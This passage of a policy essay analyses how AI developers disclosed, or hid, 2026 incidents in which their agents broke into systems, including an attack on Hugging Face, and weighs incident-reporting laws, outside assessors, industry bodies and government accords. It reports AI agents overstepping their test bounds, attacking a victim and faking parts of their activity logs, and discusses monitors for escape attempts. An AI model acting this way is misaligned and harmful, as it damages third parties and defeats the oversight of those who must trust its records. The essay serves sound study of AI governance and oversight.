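OpenAI disclosed the most and faced the most legal trouble. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told it to preserve evidence about two weeks after its admission, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General described the group as demanding transparency and accountability in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama opened an investigation later that month (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and California followed with its subpoena and lawsuit.

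Anthropic, which also disclosed early, faced milder consequences. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both Anthropic and OpenAI pause development. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both companies, but the lawsuit he filed two months later names only OpenAI. Meta and Google, which spoke only after press reports, are not named either. Google's delay brought it some bad publicity, which is much less serious than a state lawsuit.

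Severity and candour went together in these cases, so the dates cannot show whether developers were punished for their candour or for the severity of the attacks. The Hugging Face attack was by far the most serious. Hundreds of agents took part for about two and a half days, whereas Google's model guessed a password or used exposed ones and then stopped. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so OpenAI would probably have faced investigations even if it had published nothing after 21 July.

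The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is also poor evidence that developers were punished for disclosing. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the admission cannot have caused the inquiry. The inquiry also covers companies whether or not they disclosed their accidents, so a developer could not have avoided it by staying silent.

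The effect of liability on disclosure depends on how much a company loses by admitting an accident compared with having others expose it. Suppose a developer loses 0.02 by admitting an accident, as in the earlier calculation, and 0.03 if a journalist exposes it. Ignoring any benefit to others, the developer expects to lose less by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below two thirds. If lawsuits add 0.01 to both losses, that threshold rises to 75%. If they add 0.01 only when the company hid the accident, the threshold falls to 50%. Lawsuits can therefore make silence more attractive if they add the same loss in both cases, but they make it less attractive if they penalize only concealment.

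California's lawsuit could both encourage and discourage disclosure. Bonta's main claims concern inadequate safeguards and misleading assurances, which would be just as serious if a journalist had uncovered them. He also complains that OpenAI withheld information, which should encourage other developers to be more forthcoming with regulators. But he often relies on things OpenAI chose to publish, and company lawyers may pay most attention to that. They could reasonably advise the next developer to confirm the break-in and tell the victim, but omit the warning signs.

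There is no clear sign yet that disclosure slowed after the lawsuit. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the filing, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. Companies take weeks to negotiate such agreements, so OpenAI had almost certainly decided on this one earlier. By early December only about three weeks had passed since the filing, and OpenAI had never published major accounts of its failures much more than once a month. A better test will be whether its next accident report is as frank as the one from August.

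Any chilling effect may also have started before the lawsuit. If Bonta's account is accurate, OpenAI was already giving his investigators very little information by the autumn, while it continued to publish reports. A company under investigation has good reason to release facts it selects itself and avoid answering other people's questions.

### The incidents nobody disclosed

All these comparisons leave out break-ins that never became public. An incident that a company has kept hidden has no publication date, so it can't lengthen the average delay. The five cases in the table therefore make developers look faster to disclose than they are. The table also omits the incidents that outsiders missed, which makes outsiders look better at finding them than they are.

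California's figure suggests how much may be undisclosed at one company, but there is no comparable figure for the others. Anthropic, unusually, published how many test runs it searched. It found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, although its later report of a fourth break-in suggests that the search may not have covered everything. Meta and Google may have had fewer incidents than OpenAI, or they may have searched less thoroughly, so counts of published incidents don't reliably show which company had fewer.

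## Which arrangements could keep disclosure going under race pressure?

Developers disclosed several break-ins by their agents without any legal duty to do so, but outsiders can't tell how many others they kept quiet about. To keep disclosure going in a race, an arrangement would have to let outsiders see when a developer withholds an incident, and make disclosure less damaging to the developer. It would also have to keep rivals from learning where a developer stands in the race, and bind the developer most tempted to stay quiet. Governments and companies tried or proposed several arrangements in 2025 and 2026, and each is weak on at least one of these requirements.

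### Laws that require incident reports

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a death or injury results.
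- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

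At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The criterion closest to being met was deception, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local says the duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation, and the attack began in one. But the law exempts tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. A stricter official could arguably have asked for a report, but only after deciding that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

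The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. This keeps the details from rivals and spares the company some embarrassment, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether anyone is reporting. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. A lack of reports could mean that no incidents had happened or that nobody had reported them. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which should make reporting a little easier to check.

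The 15-day deadline would have forced earlier reporting in some of the summer's cases if the law had covered break-ins during tests. Google learned of its cases in late July, so it would have had to tell California by mid-August, about five weeks before it told the public. But the deadline starts at discovery, and Anthropic found its April break-in only when it searched its records in July. Such a deadline doesn't make developers look for incidents and may even discourage them from looking.

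Other parts of SB 53 partly make up for this. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large developers must normally send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and must not make materially misleading statements about such risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the public report incidents (Governor of California, 2025). Staff, like pilots, can therefore report things their employer would rather hide.

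New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sends reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Illinois's SB 315 was the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors can look for incidents that a developer missed or hid.

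In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code that helps them show compliance, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

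Kara makes seven recommendations. Reporting duties would cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents could be traced to their developers more reliably. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would then have to plan repairs and share the lessons, and regulators would check that the repairs were made. Governments would test safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

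The first two changes might have led OpenAI to disclose the unauthorised message board that its staff noticed in late May, but only if someone there had recognised it as a near miss. Tracing agents would do more to expose a failure to disclose. A developer would find it much harder to keep its role secret if victims such as Hugging Face could find out for themselves whose agents had attacked them.

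OpenAI has also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would help if developers are not looking for such conduct, but a duty to monitor does not by itself require them to report what they find.

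### Making concealment cost more than candour

A developer has more reason to admit an accident if a safe harbour reduces the loss from admitting it, or if a penalty increases the loss from being caught hiding it. In the earlier example, a developer loses 0.02 by admitting an accident and 0.03 if a journalist exposes it. If the chance of exposure is only 20%, the developer loses 0.006 on average by staying silent, so it keeps quiet. A penalty for concealment would have to exceed 0.07, three and a half times the loss from admitting the accident, to make admission the better choice. If a safe harbour halved the loss from admission, a penalty of just over 0.02 would be enough. If better detection raised the chance of exposure to 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed 0.01, even without a safe harbour.

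SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is a small sum for the leading developers, so the fine alone probably won't persuade them to report an accident they expect nobody else to discover. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests something like a bond, which developers would pay up front and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. A bond could be much larger than SB 53's fines, and nobody would have to sue to collect it. But if joining is voluntary, the developer that most wants to hide its accidents can refuse to pay.

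A safe harbour also has to leave victims some protection. A compromise could stop prosecutors from using a company's report as evidence but leave the company liable for the damage itself. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own publications, which shows why developers might value even this limited safe harbour.

### How an assessor can check a claim without revealing secrets

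*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for developers to make claims that others can verify. One was to let an outside auditor inspect confidential evidence and publish a judgement on it. The public then doesn't have to trust the developer's word, and the evidence stays hidden from rivals.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 95% of agents' attempts to escape a test. An assessor could work on the developer's computers, design 1,000 escape attempts that the monitoring team has never seen, and count how many the system catches. The assessor would then publish its verdict, a general description of its method, and a list of anything it couldn't check. A rival would learn whether the monitoring works, but not how to build it.

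Checking that a developer has reported all its incidents is much harder. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. An assessor reading runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. So an assessor needs either automated searches, which can make mistakes, or access to employees who can say where to look.

How much rivals learn also depends on which claim an assessor checks. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without people. Publishing it served the public, but it also gave rivals information about Anthropic's position in the race, which was more believable because it came from an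 outsider. An assessor who checked only whether a company's safeguards were adequate would reveal less about its progress.

Lawmakers may soon have to choose between public and confidential disclosure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworked federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Rivals would learn less from these disclosures if developers sent them to the government in confidence instead of publishing them.

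### Who controls what OpenAI's assessors publish?

In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and finally countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

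On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to |
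| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff in advance |
| Goodfire | Examine the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are the clearest about publication. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

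These terms give OpenAI more control over the evidence than over the conclusions. In some cases, readers will also know that OpenAI removed something or declined to confirm it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its own limits essential.

The terms improve on those of a trial that METR and Redwood Research ran between 21 July and 11 August. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Mission Local reports that outside researchers in a separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded.

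Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, and points to OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

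OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some restrictions are reasonable, since companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Keeping devices on site and requiring a cooling-off period before an assessor works for a competitor would address that worry. The limits on conversations with staff are harder to justify, because a worried employee is particularly likely to know about an incident that isn't obvious from the records.

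OpenAI did more than the law required, as Mowshowitz acknowledges. But a company that chooses its assessors and negotiates their access can also decide not to renew the arrangement. The agreements depend on OpenAI wanting the public's trust, and they are weakest if it comes to believe that openness will make it lose the race.

### Bodies that the industry runs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In late September the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release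 and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The Standards Authority would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers and is overseen by a government agency. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that it expels can lose its business. But a developer expelled by the Standards Authority could keep selling its models unless insurers, customers or the government refused to deal with it. Without such a penalty, the Authority would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program than INPO, the nuclear industry's inspector.

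The Information reported that the founders had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the White House. They may therefore not have chosen this weakness. Common standards could still help by specifying what each member must report, which would make a missing report easier to notice.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a separate proposal, mainly about security. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft for comment on 4 August, according to Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Participants would have to disclose certain accidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The reporting deadlines would be four business days and 30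 days. Google took about seven weeks to confirm its break-ins, well past the longer deadline.

SAFE is meant to let organisations learn from accidents confidentially, but a private agreement can't protect participants from subpoenas or lawsuits, or bind companies that don't join. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* names Hugging Face among the organisations involved. Victims and security companies have good reason to want accident reports and probably have fewer accidents of their own to report, so their support is weak evidence that the leading model developers would file them.

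An exchange can also collect reports from outsiders. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, which lets anyone report a flaw in an AI system and routes the report to every organisation that needs it. This would be useful for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. In July, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reports from outsiders don't depend on developers' willingness to disclose, but they can't reveal an accident that only the developers' staff know about.

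### Promises to governments

The White House accord of September 2026 covers SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI business), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December officials met the companies and announced dates, according to CNA:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly.
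- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company that misses a date or hires a lenient auditor. None of the announced steps requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or tell its rivals about an accident. But the dates improve on the White House commitments of 2023, which set no deadline for a safety report. Outsiders will be able to see in January whether each company has named an auditor. The accord also includes Meta and Musk's company, which have published less about safety than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, so even an unenforceable promise may have had some effect.

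The Paris declaration came out of a remote meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron held with governments and companies on 9 November. Seven companies signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to provide information about known risks and to plan how to interrupt their models. Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable and no penalties. Nobody can say when a company has broken such a promise, and each company could try to withhold an awkward result by calling it sensitive. Mistral's signature is a reason for caution, because by June the company still hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

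The table applies the four tests to the main arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. The entries are judgements, and those for the two industry bodies are provisional because neither had settled its rules in the plans described above.

| Arrangement | Makes silence visible | Lowers the cost of candour | Protects position information | Binds the most tempted developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
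| Incident-reporting laws | Only if someone checks the records | Slightly, where reports are confidential | Mostly | Yes, for the incidents they cover |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Partly, within the agreed scope | Slightly | Mostly, depending on the claim | No |
| Standards Authority | Possibly, with common standards | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| SAFE | Slightly | Slightly, without legal protection | Probably | No |
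| White House accord | Yes, for missed dates | No | Yes | In name only |
| Paris declaration | Barely | No | Mostly | No |

Only laws can bind a developer that doesn't want to take part, but existing laws miss many of the incidents that matter. Assessors can find such incidents, but so far they mostly get access only when a developer invites them. A law that required assessors and guaranteed their right to describe what a company had withheld would bind unwilling developers and could uncover incidents that existing laws miss. Such a law is plausible, since Illinois already requires auditors.

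### Three objections

Some critics think safety bodies will protect large companies from competition. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The danger is real for the Standards Authority, because its three founders could write testing rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow and then certify the auditors who apply them. The danger is much smaller for incident laws, because SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and companies with few incidents have few reports to write. An industry body could reduce the danger by giving smaller developers and outsiders seats on its board, though this would make it slower to reach agreement.

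Another worry is that companies will report only what the law requires, and that lawyers will discourage anything more. A company that once published a long account of a near miss might file a short form instead. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory with voluntary reporting. In aviation, for example, pilots must report accidents to the government but can choose whether to tell NASA about their mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, also considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. California law required no report of the Hugging Face attack, yet OpenAI published 37 pages about it. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusually strong pressure, but it suggests that a legal minimum does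 not always stop companies from disclosing more.

The objection most closely tied to the race is that domestic rules hold back a country's own developers but not their foreign rivals. EU rules partly avoid this because they cover any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, though they don't reach a foreign developer that sells only in its own country. The objection is strong when a rule makes developers slow down, since a company could lose its lead through a month's delay. A duty to report accidents gives it little force, because writing a report takes some staff time and foreign rivals learn nothing from a report made to a regulator in confidence. The regulator can then warn other developers about the fault without naming the company that found it.
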